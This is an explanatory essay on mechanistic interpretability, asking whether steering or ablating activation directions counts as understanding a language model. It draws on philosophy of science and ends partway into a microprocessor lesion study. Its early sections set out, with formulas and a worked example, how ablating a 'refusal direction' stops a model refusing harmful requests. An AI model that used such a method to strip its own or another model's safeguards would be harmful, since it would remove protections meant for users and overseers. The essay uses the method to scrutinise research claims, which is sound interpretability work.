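# Does steering or ablating a model's behavior show that we understand the model?

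## Steering, ablation and the claim to understand a model

Steering and ablation change what a neural network does by altering its internal activity while it runs, without retraining it. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and passes them through dozens of layers before it produces the next word. Adding one fixed list of numbers partway through (steering), or deleting one component of the numbers already there (ablation), can turn on or off a behavior such as refusing harmful requests. Both techniques belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internal computations of neural networks to explain their behavior.

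The field's working definition of understanding does not settle whether someone who can switch a behavior on and off understands how the model produces it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behavior, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach other practical goals, such as more precise control. By this definition, control shows understanding only if it comes from knowledge of the mechanisms, and a steering vector can work without that knowledge.

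### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a list of numbers that changes from layer to layer. A token's list at a given layer is called an activation. Since its length is fixed, we can treat it as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Gemma 2-2B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers and 2,304 numbers per token at each layer.

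Each layer holds two kinds of component. Attention moves information between tokens: for each token it computes weights over the tokens so far and brings in a weighted mixture of what they carry. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one token at a time, multiplying the activation by a matrix, applying a simple nonlinear function and multiplying by a second matrix. Neither component overwrites the activation. Each adds its output to it, attention first and then the MLP:

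activation after the layer = activation before it + attention output + MLP output

This running sum is the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains that the residual stream at any layer equals the token's starting values plus everything the components have written up to that point. A small vector that a researcher adds at layer 10 can therefore alter a whole reply, because it stays in the sum for every later layer to read unless some component writes its opposite.

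### Computing a direction and intervening on it

A direction is a vector in activation space that researchers propose as the carrier of a concept or behavior. The usual way to find one is difference in means. One runs the model on two sets of prompts that differ in the respect of interest, records the activations at the same layer and token position, averages each set and subtracts:

r = (average activation on set A) − (average activation on set B)

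In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) computed candidate directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, one for every layer at each of several token positions after the instruction. They then tested the candidates on separate validation prompts and kept the one that controlled refusal most strongly while affecting other behavior least. Because they chose the direction for its effect on prompts of this kind, only its success on different kinds of prompts can count as a discovery.

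Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation, with α setting the strength:

h′ = h + αr

Directional ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along the direction. Here r must have length one, so one first divides it by its length:

h′ = h − (r·h)r

The term r·h is the dot product of r and h, which we get by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. This number, called the projection, measures how far h extends along r.

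A three-dimensional example shows both operations. Let h = (2, 1, 0) and r = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length one. The projection of h on r is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Ablation subtracts 2r = (1.2, 1.6, 0) and leaves (0.8, −0.6, 0), whose projection on r is zero. Steering with α = 3 adds 3r = (1.8, 2.4, 0) to h and gives (3.8, 3.4, 0), whose projection on r is 5.

Steering shifts all activations by the same amount, so it preserves the differences between them. Ablation subtracts each activation's own component along r, which erases any differences in that direction. Ablating the steered point (3.8, 3.4, 0) again gives (0.8, −0.6, 0), so later layers receive the same activation in both cases. Arditi and colleagues add their direction at a single layer but ablate it at every layer and every token, which keeps later components from writing it back in.

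*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) treats steering and ablation as two tests: if a direction reliably mediates a behavior, adding it should induce the behavior and ablating it should suppress the behavior. Ablation has its own weakness, because it sets the activations' projection onto the direction to zero, which need not be a neutral value. If the projection is normally far from zero, ablation moves the activations outside their usual range. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) reports that ablation made one model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, produce nonsense. When a behavior disappears because the whole model has broken down, we learn little about how the model produced it.

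### Tools aimed at the mechanism

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with the corresponding activation from another run. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with Paris and "The Colosseum is in" with Rome. A researcher stores the activations from the Colosseum run, swaps one of them into the Eiffel Tower run at a chosen layer and token, and then lets the model finish the run. If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, the swapped activation carried information that later layers used. Researchers usually measure the effect as the change in a score, such as the gap between the model's raw scores for Paris and Rome. Repeating the swap at every layer and token shows where the answer is sensitive to it.

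A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections said to carry out a behavior. The best-known circuit continues repeated sequences. Given A B C A B, a model should predict C, and in small transformers two attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) do this together. A head in an early layer adds to each position some information about the previous token, so the position of C now contains information about B. When the model reaches the second B, an "induction head" in a later layer uses that information to locate C and raises the probability of C as the next token. Because each head has a specific role and the two act in a fixed order, researchers can predict what will fail if they remove either one. They test a proposed circuit by ablating it, and also by replacing everything outside it to see whether it can produce the behavior alone. Barez and colleagues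 estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in the behavior and is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once.

Sparse autoencoders address the choice of parts. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes it a poor unit of explanation. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rewrite an activation h as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, commonly several times larger than the number of dimensions. Training minimises

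‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where ĥ is the rewritten activation, z is the list of feature strengths and λ is the price of using many features at once. People, or other language models, then name each feature after the texts on which it is most active, and one can steer along a feature as along any other direction. The names are hypotheses. Many different dictionaries can do about equally well on this objective, as Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, point out, so a good score does not show that these features are the units in which the model computes.

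### Four claims that sound alike

Suppose a researcher reports that a model "has a formality direction". The sentence could mean any of the following:

- Information is present. From the activations, one can tell whether the coming reply will be formal.
- An intervention changes behavior. Adding the direction makes replies more formal. This is a control claim.
- The model normally uses this variable. On ordinary prompts, with nobody intervening, later layers read the value along this direction and set the tone by it.
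- The model computes the behavior by these steps. Certain heads pick up cues in the request and write the value, and certain MLP layers turn it into a choice of words. This is a mechanism claim.

Doctors used aspirin for some seventy years before anyone knew how it worked. After Bayer began selling it in 1899, they could bring down a fever with it, adjust the dose and predict the result. In 1971 the pharmacologist John Vane showed that aspirin blocks the body's production of prostaglandins, substances that play a part in pain, fever and inflammation. Doctors had been right about what aspirin did, but they could not infer from its effects how the body normally works. Relief from aspirin does not show that a lack of aspirin caused the headache. Knowing the mechanism also let researchers connect effects that had seemed separate. Aspirin can damage the stomach lining because prostaglandins protect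 it.

Information can be present in a language model's activations without giving us control over its behavior. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2-2B about real places and invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From layer 5 onwards, both a simple classifier on the activations and the difference-in-means direction separated the two kinds of question perfectly. But adding the difference-in-means direction made the model refuse less and fabricate more. The researchers built another direction from the output weights of cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately". It detected invented names about as well, and adding it cut fabrication from about 70% to about 40%.

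Part of the problem may be how classifiers learn. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) finds that they learn directions that predict a concept but have little effect on later layers. Restricting the classifier to directions with large downstream effects substantially improved steering and only slightly worsened detection. Better steering still doesn't show whether the model itself uses the direction.

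To settle that, we need to know what the model does without intervention. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) used a task where they knew this. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. They then flipped a single bit of the state, one that depended on the order of the moves, inside the activation and left the written text unchanged. If the model computes from that bit, it should apply the next move to the altered state. It did so on 80% of test items in one version of the task and 91% in another. Edits of the same rank in random subspaces had this effect on about 2% of items. When the researchers changed the upcoming move, the answer changed to match. This is good evidence that the model uses the bit, since later computation treated the edited value as the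 state.

Ordinary steering vectors produced a different result. Shih and colleagues gave a Qwen model scrambled examples of turning present tense into past, and a Llama model scrambled examples of translating English into Spanish. They then tested whether a steering vector that restored the right answer did so by recreating the activation the model reaches when the examples are in order. Transplanting that activation at the steered layer alone had less than 2% of the effect of transplanting at that layer and all later ones. The steering vector had a similarly small effect when shrunk to the size of the natural difference between the ordered and scrambled activations. The vectors that worked were 77 times that size in Qwen and 26 times in Llama, and they achieved 54% and 82% of the effect of the multi-layer transplant. They therefore did not put the model into the state it normally reaches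 at that point. The experiment covers only one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there, and the natural state may lie partly in other tokens or layers. It shows that a vector can control a behavior without recreating the state the model normally uses to produce it, but not how often this happens.

Researchers can show that a model uses a variable without knowing the steps by which it does so. In one version of the state-tracking task, cutting a single attention connection removed 94% of the edit's effect. In the other, no single component accounted for more than 24%, and a route of four connections accounted for about 69%. The researchers identified the variable in both versions, but could trace nearly all of what the model did with it in only the first.

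Published work often fails to distinguish these claims. Joshi and colleagues sort evidence into three levels taken from the theory of causal inference: association, intervention, and counterfactuals about what would have happened in a particular case. Steering is evidence at the second level. It identifies what they call a "control handle". Calling the same vector a variable in the model's own computation would also require showing that it works on other data, affects little else, and combines with the rest of the computation as such a variable should. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. The count depends on verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which researchers may use out of habit, so it is a better measure of loose wording than of error. Some papers are more careful. *There Is More to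 Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same two formulas as Arditi and colleagues, but presents them as tests of whether a direction is relevant, and explicitly not as proof that it mediates the behavior.

### Relying on a steered model in new conditions

Suppose a hospital runs a model with a vector added to make it admit uncertainty instead of inventing answers. The supplier tested the vector on short questions in English, but staff then start giving the model long patient records, some of them in other languages. The control claim covers the conditions of the test. Whether it extends to the new conditions depends on whether what the vector exploited is still present, and a control claim alone does not identify what that is. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) recounts earlier findings that the effect of steering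 varies substantially with the concept, the prompt template and the layer, and can weaken when the inputs change.

A supporter of useful control can reasonably answer that we should measure reliability directly. Bhattarai and Alhanai did something like this for six models and 38 datasets. They computed a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared distance between the two average activations divided by the spread within each set, and found that it correlated at 0.76 with how strongly the vector shifted the model's answers. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) similarly finds that steering is unreliable mainly where the differences between individual pairs of prompts point in different directions. An engineer can therefore predict a good deal about where a vector will work without knowing any mechanism. But Bhattarai and Alhanai tested each vector with multiple-choice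 questions from the held-out half of the dataset it came from, whereas the hospital's records resemble no such dataset.

Joshi and colleagues make the same point against the pragmatic view, defended by Neel Nanda and others, that success on well-chosen practical tasks is the right measure of progress. They argue that such success is informative only if whatever produced it also holds beyond those tasks. The pragmatist can answer that wider testing will show whether it does, much as doctors came to trust aspirin through decades of use. The dispute is then about what an explanation would have to provide that a well-tested method of control does not, such as correct predictions about untested cases.

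## What philosophy of science asks of an explanation

In 1948 the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and the circumstances in which it happened. The same deduction, made earlier, would have predicted the event, so on their view explanation and prediction share one logical form. Douglas, in *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* (2009), recounts how philosophers abandoned this view. One well-known difficulty is that we can deduce from a falling barometer that rain is likely, but nobody thinks the barometer explains the rain.

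Pushing the barometer's needle down by hand does not make it rain. Perhaps a variable explains an outcome when we could change the outcome by changing the variable. This idea leads to the best philosophical case for counting successful steering as understanding.

### Knowing what would have happened

James Woodward developed this idea into a theory in his 2003 book *Making Things Happen*. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Woodward holds that the possibility of intervention is essential to both causation and explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) says that C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or its probability. An intervention is a change to C that can affect E only through C. To explain why E has its actual value, we state how E depends on C and what value C has. This also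 lets us work out what E would have been if C had been different.

Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, show how little this requires. Suppose a plant's height follows the equation

height = a₁ × water + a₂ × fertilizer + U

where U stands for unknown sources of error. The equation is no law of nature, and it leaves out roots and cells altogether. Still, if extra water changes the height by roughly the predicted amount, we have learned something about what the height depends on. Hitchcock and Woodward count the equation as explanatory, though only minimally. A theory of the plant's physiology would explain more deeply.

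A steering experiment can produce an equation of the same kind. We vary the projection of a model's activations on a vector r, record how often the model refuses, and obtain a curve:

probability of refusal = g(projection on r)

With this curve, we can say what the model would have done with a request if the projection had been lower. By Woodward's standard, we have explained, in a shallow way, why the model refused. Doctors who prescribed aspirin before 1971 had explanations of this kind too. Woodward meant this standard for science in general, not as a weaker one for neural networks.

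Not every steering result meets this standard. Hitchcock and Woodward imagine someone watering the plant with a high-pressure hose that damages it. The plant gets more water, but the damage separately affects its height, so the result does not test the equation relating water to height. A steering vector large enough to disturb everything else in the activation has the same defect.

The equation must also hold near the values that the system actually has. To see why, take Galileo's law of fall, h = 4.9t², with the height h in metres and the time t in seconds. Hitchcock and Woodward consider doctored versions of it, with an extra term that vanishes at a few chosen heights. One such version is

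h + (h − 5)(h − 10) = 4.9t²

For drops from 5 and 10 metres the extra term is zero, and the formula gives the right time. For a drop from 7 metres the left side is 7 + 2 × (−3) = 1, which implies a fall of 0.45 seconds instead of 1.2. The formula correctly predicts the effect of raising the object from 5 metres to 10, but it doesn't explain the fall. Researchers who test a steering vector only at strength zero and at one well-tuned strength have also checked just two points, and infinitely many curves would fit both.

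This condition excludes some successful steering. The vectors that worked for Shih and colleagues were many times larger than the natural difference between activations. Even on the account of explanation most favorable to control, the model's response to vectors that large is little evidence of why it answers as it does on ordinary prompts.

Explanations above the threshold differ in depth. Hitchcock and Woodward list several ways one explanation can be deeper than another, and suggest that the most fundamental is turning a background condition into a variable. Galileo's law of falling bodies holds for modest heights on Earth. Newton's theory includes the planet's mass and radius, so we can also use it to calculate how long a fall would take on Mars. When we measure a refusal curve on short English requests, the language and the length of the conversation are background conditions. With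 a deeper account, we could predict how the curve changes with them. On this view, knowing the mechanism is valuable because it lets us answer more questions about what would happen under different conditions.

The account requires someone to choose the variables, which is a serious weakness when it is applied to neural networks. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, argues that the account places too few constraints on that choice. As a result, it either gives no reason to prefer the explanations of biology or psychology to fine-grained physical ones, or it favors explanations so abstract that they are nearly empty. An activation space of 2,304 dimensions has infinitely many directions to choose from. Two researchers might find different directions that both control refusal. Each would have an equation that meets the account's requirements,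 but they couldn't use the account to determine which direction, if either, the model normally uses.

### Manipulating a thing and having a theory of it

Ian Hacking drew a more limited conclusion from successful manipulation. *Representing and Intervening* (1983) describes a search for quarks, particles whose charge is a fraction of the electron's. The physicists put an electric charge on a very cold ball of niobium and changed it gradually. If the charge passed from negative to positive at a third of the electron's charge instead of at zero, there was a loose quark on the ball. A friend told Hacking that they changed the charge by spraying the ball with positrons or electrons. Hacking concluded that "if you can spray them then they are real", as quoted by the blog Oddly Influenced (2025).

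This is realism about electrons, and it leaves open whether any theory of electrons is true. Sankey (2012), *Reference, Success and Entity Realism*, presents it as a retreat from the truth of theories to the reality of the things they describe. Applied to steering, it would mean that someone who can reliably make a model refuse is justified in believing that they are acting on something real inside the model, but not yet in believing any account of how it works.

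Even believing that an entity exists may require more than one kind of success. In the experiment, researchers used electrons to find something else, and *What is Hacking's argument for entity realism?* (2016) describes the view as covering entities that scientists manipulate to study other phenomena. A direction does not yet meet this standard if researchers can use it only to switch on the refusals they used to find it. It would come closer if they could use it to learn something else, such as whether a disguised request gets through because the model fails to detect the harm or because it detects the harm and answers anyway.

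Critics have doubted whether Hacking offers an argument at all. Reviewing *Representing and Intervening* in the London Review of Books, Hilary Putnam suggested that Hacking may have made only a psychological observation about what convinces us. The 2016 paper distinguishes five possible readings of Hacking's argument, including one on which it is not an argument.

Others object that the criterion lets in too much. A "hole" in a semiconductor is a place where an electron is missing. Engineers inject holes into transistors and control their flow, and the devices work. Yet the material contains only atoms and electrons, and the hole is a convenient way to describe what many of them do together. Similarly, a steering vector may control a model's behavior very well and still be a summary of many separate processes, with no single variable behind it.

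In the tradition that Carl Craver helped to found, an explanation describes a mechanism, meaning the parts whose organized activities produce the phenomenon. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on causal approaches gives the example of the nerve impulse, which one explains by describing the cell membrane, the positions of its channels, the ions on either side, and the order in which the channels open and close. A randomized trial can show that a drug brings about recovery without revealing any of the corresponding steps in the body. Craver (2007) asked for even more detail than the nerve impulse example gives. He called Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's model of the nerve impulse a "mechanism sketch" because it gave the channels a role but did not specify the molecular machinery that opens them.

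By this standard, "this vector carries refusal" is hardly even a sketch of an explanation. To explain refusal, we would have to say which components write to the direction, what they respond to, which later components read it, and how their output produces the opening words of a refusal. The account of the induction circuit has this form.

Barez and colleagues give formulas for testing such an account:

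necessity = 1 − (score with the named parts ablated) / (normal score)

sufficiency = (score with all other parts replaced) / (normal score)

Suppose a model normally refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests. If it refuses 18 when the parts named as the circuit are ablated, their necessity is 0.8. If it refuses 63 when everything else is replaced, their sufficiency is 0.7. Naming the entire network as the circuit would trivially raise both scores, so researchers also require that a circuit contain nothing superfluous. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, note that these requirements are in tension and that there may be no circuit that satisfies all of them.

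Woodward's and Craver's accounts of explanation are more similar than they look. Craver uses elements of Woodward's account to say what it is for one part to affect another, and Hitchcock and Woodward agree that filling in the steps between cause and effect improves an explanation. Both accounts rely on the same form of experiment, but mechanists like Craver want it done on the parts as well.

Philosophers disagree about how many parts an explanation should include, and in how much detail. Several, including Robert Batterman and Mazviita Chirimuuta, have objected that leaving out detail can make an explanation better. This objection is unusually strong for neural networks, because anyone who has the weights can list every multiplication between a prompt and its reply without explaining anything. Craver can answer that only relevant detail counts. But then we need a way to tell which details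 are relevant, and one sign that we have found them is that the account gets shorter.

### Compression

Michael Friedman proposed in 1974 that science gives us understanding by reducing the number of separate facts we have to accept without explanation. For example, Newton's theory covers both falling stones and the planets, which previously had separate laws from Galileo and Kepler. Philip Kitcher developed the idea from 1981 onwards. In his version, an explanation belongs to a system that derives many conclusions by reusing a few patterns of argument.

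Information theory offers a way to put a number on this. Under the principle of minimum description length, we prefer the explanation with the smallest total

total length = length of the explanation + length of the data given the explanation

with both terms in bits. The second term is −log₂ P(data | explanation), which is roughly the cost of recording whatever the explanation gets wrong or leaves uncertain.

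Suppose a model refuses about half of 1,000 requests. Listing the outcomes takes 1,000 bits. A rule that is right 95% of the time leaves about 286 bits of corrections, so it saves 714 bits, minus the bits needed to state the rule. Suppose the rule is that the model refuses when the projection on r exceeds some threshold. For a model the size of Gemma 2-2B, r is a list of 2,304 numbers, which takes 18,432 bits at 8 bits each. The rule would have to cover about 26,000 requests before it saved more bits than r takes up. Even that figure is too low, because it leaves out the part of the model that must run before the projection can be computed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define the length of an explanation relative to a background theory, so researchers who claim compression should state what they have put in the background.

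A false explanation can compress the data much better. An example could be the rule that the model refuses whenever a request contains one of ten words, such as "bomb" or "poison". Choosing ten words from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 160 bits. If the rule is right 90% of the time, correcting its errors takes another 469 bits, for a total of 629. The rule compresses the data, but it may be wrong about the model, which could be responding to what the request means.

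Hitchcock and Woodward have their own objection to Kitcher's theory that explanation is unification. A man who takes birth control pills does not get pregnant, but the pills are not the reason. Kitcher rejects the pill explanation because another one, which cites the man's sex, belongs to a more unified system. But if an account explains nothing whenever a more unified rival exists, then Galileo's law explains nothing now that we have Newton's, which is hard to accept. Hitchcock and Woodward conclude that Kitcher's theory can set a minimum standard for explanation or allow degrees of depth, but has trouble doing both.

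Still, compression does rule out some explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi take from the physicist David Deutsch the idea that good explanations are hard to vary, and they define an explanation as hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of log(accuracy) − complexity. With both terms in bits, this is the total length with its sign reversed, so no small edit to a hard-to-vary explanation would shorten the total. An account with an exception for every awkward case will usually fail this test, because some of its exceptions add more to complexity than to log(accuracy).

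They also recommend a stricter method called compact proofs, which uses an explanation of a network to prove that its accuracy is at least a certain value. Running the network on every possible input gives the exact accuracy, but it is the longest proof. A good explanation allows a much shorter proof with a bound close to the true accuracy. Nobody yet knows how to do this for large models, and the measurements of compression come from small networks.

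### New prediction

The keyword rule is wrong about plainly harmful requests that contain none of the ten words. Predicting new data might expose this error, but compressing the data already collected won't.

Imre Lakatos judged research programmes by whether they predicted facts that nobody expected. For example, Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict that the comet of 1682 would return around the end of 1758, and it did. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use a distinction they trace to Lakatos, between how well an explanation fits the data its makers had and how well it fits data they had not seen.

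Douglas judges all explanations this way. People need explanations to work out what to expect, because the world is too complicated to keep in their heads, and they need the resulting predictions to test the explanations. A prediction is new if the person making it doesn't already know the result, so a claim about which fossils a certain rock contains can be new even though the fossils have been there all along. Douglas, following Peter Lipton, argues that prediction has an advantage over fitting known facts because nobody can fudge a theory to fit a result they don't know.

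The economist John Maynard Keynes thought this advantage was an illusion, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation*. People who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason for it, and on this view the support comes from that reason. Magnus and Douglas (2013), in *State of the field*, grant that the value of prediction is instrumental, but reply that scientists can rarely, if ever, get the same assurance another way.

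Interpretability researchers seem to need that assurance more than most researchers do, because they can choose among dozens of layers, several token positions, any steering strength and many ways of scoring a reply.

Researchers can measure how well an explanation makes new predictions about a network by writing down the probability it assigns to each outcome before running the model, then comparing that with the probability a rival explanation assigns. If the explanation assigns 0.9 to what happens and the rival assigns 0.85, the explanation gains log₂(0.9/0.85), or about 0.08 bits. If the rival assigns 0.1, the explanation gains more than 3 bits. Only the second prediction was risky, so an easy way to pass is to predict what everyone expects, for example that a vector chosen for causing refusals on one set of harmless requests will cause them on another.

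The hypothesis that this vector carries refusal could be tested with risky predictions. One could fix a threshold on the projection onto the vector in advance and use it to predict the model's response to individual borderline requests, including some where a careful reader of the request would guess wrong. One could also predict that whenever rewording a request gets the model to answer, the projection has fallen. If the model answers while the projection stays high, either something else can override the vector or the hypothesis is false.

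### Transfer

Transfer means that an explanation holds for inputs, tasks or models other than those used to develop it. Hitchcock and Woodward give a good reason to distinguish transfer from unification. They imagine two neural circuits, one found in animals from snails to humans and the other in a single species of snail. The description of the first applies to far more animals, but both descriptions might hold under exactly the same interventions. If so, neither explains its circuit more deeply. Explanatory depth comes from knowing how the particular system would behave if it were different.

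A complete account of one language model would be a real explanation even if no other model worked that way. Transfer to new inputs matters more than transfer to other models, because a deployed model will receive new inputs. If the hypothesis is that one vector controls refusal, the same vector would have to predict and control refusals in other languages and late in long conversations.

Averages can conceal a failure here. Barez and colleagues propose to check whether an intervention has the same effect on different wordings of one request:

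consistency = 1 − (variance of the effect) / (average of the squared effect)

The score is 1 if the effect is identical for every wording. If ablating a direction lowers the probability of refusal by 0.9 for half of the wordings and by 0.1 for the other half, the variance is 0.16 and the average squared effect is 0.41, so the score is about 0.61. That seems high for an intervention that does almost nothing for half of the wordings. The same framework includes a measure called coverage, the share of inputs on which the effect exceeds some minimum. With a minimum of 0.2, the coverage in this example is 50%, which shows the problem more clearly.

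Researchers generally can't transfer a vector from one model to another, because the models may have different numbers of dimensions, and even dimensions with the same index need not correspond. They instead repeat the method in each model, subtracting the average activations on one set of prompts from the average on another. This gives a nonzero vector in practically any network, even an untrained one, so finding "a refusal direction" in twenty models shows little by itself. Even if all the vectors control refusal, an explanation transfers only if the same account of what raises the projection onto the vector, and what uses that projection, is correct in each model.

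### Understanding as an ability

The tests so far apply to explanations, but Henk de Regt, in *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017), looks at the people who use them. In his view, scientists understand a phenomenon when they can explain it with a theory they find intelligible, meaning that they can see the theory's characteristic consequences without calculating exactly. Someone who thinks of a gas as a crowd of moving molecules can see that heating it in a closed container will raise the pressure, because faster molecules strike the walls harder and more often. Douglas takes up an earlier version of this idea, by de Regt and Dennis Dieks, because a person with this skill can think of new predictions to test.

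The skill of understanding something is different from the feeling of understanding it. Douglas cites J. D. Trout's argument that overconfidence and hindsight alone can produce that feeling. Once we know how something turned out, almost any explanation of it seems to make sense.

Barez and colleagues suggest a direct measurement. Researchers show people an explanation, ask them to predict the model's behavior on new inputs, and compare their accuracy with that of people who have not seen the explanation. The difference is the explanation's utility, so an explanation that raises accuracy from 60% to 75% has a utility of 0.15. A poor explanation could pass this test too, because explanations often come with examples, and people may learn to predict from those alone. The comparison group should therefore see the same examples.

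The claim "this vector carries refusal" does poorly on this test. Someone who has that sentence and the vector's 2,304 numbers, but no computer, can't predict anything about which requests the model will refuse. With a computer they could measure the projection onto the vector, but the prediction would then come from the computer. Knowing what raises or lowers the projection would help more. If it rose with harm to a particular person and fell when the request was framed as fiction, for example, they could predict a good deal about what the model will refuse.

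The ability does not guarantee truth, and de Regt does not claim that it does. People can reason fluently with a false theory and get many things right. An engineer may also object that a working monitor is more useful than an intuition. This is often true for running a model, but the monitor won't help us work out where to look for its failures.

### What interpretability researchers ask for

Interpretability researchers disagree about how much weight to give control. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) gives it the most, treating intervention as a fundamental goal of interpretability and using it to judge whether explanations are correct. If a method labels a feature "references to Paris", then strengthening the feature should produce more references to Paris. If it doesn't, the label is wrong or the model doesn't use the feature.

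Researchers tested four methods of reading concepts from activations, among them sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which treats an intermediate activation as if it were the model's last and reads off the words it would make most likely. They then intervened on the activations of four models of up to 8 billion parameters, trying to insert ten simple topics, such as coffee and chess, into replies to 210 open-ended prompts. They scored how often the topic appeared and how coherent the text remained. Logit-lens methods did best, but the interventions often made the text less coherent and did worse overall than asking for the topic in the prompt.

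The last result is a problem for measuring understanding by success at control. Prompting controlled the model best, but a prompt doesn't explain anything inside the model, so we can't rank explanations by how well they control it. Intervention can still refute a label, which is valuable in a field where labels are easy to produce.

The definition by Sharkey and colleagues avoids this problem because it counts control only when the control draws on knowledge of the mechanisms, which excludes prompting. Like de Regt's view, it treats understanding as an ability, and it sets a high standard for transfer by including prediction on arbitrary inputs. But it requires only one of prediction or practical success, so someone could understand a network through control alone, provided they know enough of the mechanism to achieve it. The definition doesn't specify how much of the mechanism they must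 know.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi want standards for choosing between competing explanations. They cite a case in which two teams proposed incompatible mechanisms for the same model on the same algorithmic task, although each explanation appeared valid. In their framework, an explanation is valid if it concerns the model itself, refers to real entities inside it, gives a step-by-step causal chain and makes testable predictions. They then compare valid explanations by their virtues, and rank simplicity, being hard to vary and success with new data as the most important. Current methods have clear gaps by these standards. Some features of a sparse autoencoder have little effect on the model's output, so they can act as free parameters. Circuit researchers tend to describe each circuit separately, with little explanation of how the circuits fit together or why a network should contain them.

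Barez and colleagues propose five dimensions of evaluation:

- Attribution faithfulness: the importance a method assigns to a component matches the effect of intervening on it.
- Completeness: the components account for most of the behavior.
- Stability: the findings survive changes of random seed, settings and wording.
- Causal validity: the components are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behavior.
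- Human interpretability: people can use the explanation to predict the model or repair it.

They hold that no single dimension is enough and advise researchers to report all five, including the unfavorable results. The last dimension covers new prediction, since it uses unseen inputs, but none is devoted to compression.

Specificity depends on which behaviors the researcher tests, a choice that the formula leaves open. It is the effect on the target behavior divided by the sum of the effects on all the behaviors tested, including the target. If ablating a direction changes refusal, the target, by 0.81 and the only other behavior tested by 0.09, the specificity is 0.9. If the researcher tests nine other behaviors and each changes by 0.09, it falls to 0.5. The intervention is the same in both cases, so a researcher can get a higher score by testing fewer behaviors. Barez and colleagues acknowledge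 that their metrics are not the only correct ones and that thresholds for success may be arbitrary.

They argue that successful steering is evidence that a direction causally influences behavior, but is not by itself a mechanistic explanation. Steering along that direction may alter several features at once, interact nonlinearly with the model's other computations, or work through an unintended pathway. In each case, the behavior changes as hoped even though the researcher is wrong about the mechanism.

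### Which tests are required

Hitchcock and Woodward, like Ayonrinde and Jaburi, set a minimum standard for an explanation and allow degrees above it, but the two pairs set different minimums. For Hitchcock and Woodward, an equation is an explanation if it correctly describes the effects of some interventions near the actual values. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require a valid mechanistic explanation to give a causal chain. A well-measured refusal curve meets the first minimum but not the second. Part of this disagreement is about the word "explanation", and it matters much less once we ask which claim a researcher is making.

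Someone who claims only to control a model's behavior needs evidence that the intervention works under the conditions in which people will use it, and that it does little harm elsewhere. They do not need a mechanism or a compact description, just as doctors in 1960 could reasonably prescribe aspirin without knowing how it worked.

A mechanism claim must pass two of the tests. It must name the steps, since that is what it asserts, and it must have correctly predicted at least one result that a serious rival got wrong. Otherwise a neat false story could pass all the other tests, as the keyword rule shows. Compression, transfer and the ability to reason with an explanation come in degrees, and more of one may mean less of another. Hitchcock and Woodward point out that older descriptive economics often fits particular firms and markets better than modern theory does, although the theory explains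 more. Similarly, a short account of refusal that leaves out some odd cases may explain more about the model than a long one that gets every case right.

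## Two tests with a known answer: a microprocessor and small trained networks

Nobody can look up how a language model produces a refusal, so it is hard to tell whether a test of understanding gave the right result. Two other kinds of system are easier to check. Engineers know what every part of a microprocessor does because they designed it. Nobody designs the mechanism inside a small network trained on arithmetic, but the task has an exact mathematical description, and researchers can run the network on every possible input.

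### Removing transistors one at a time

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied the MOS 6502 chip as if it were a brain. The chip ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and, in a nearly identical version, Atari's game console. An earlier project had photographed the chip's silicon under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. The resulting simulation is accurate enough to run the original games.

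As "behaviors", Jonas and Kording chose Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play them, so the chip only had to start each game. The researchers forced one transistor into its "on" state, which stops it from working as a switch, and counted a game as lost if the chip never drew the first frame. They repeated this for every transistor on the chip. Their published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors:

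| Games lost | Transistors |
|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| One | 186 |
| None | 1,565 |

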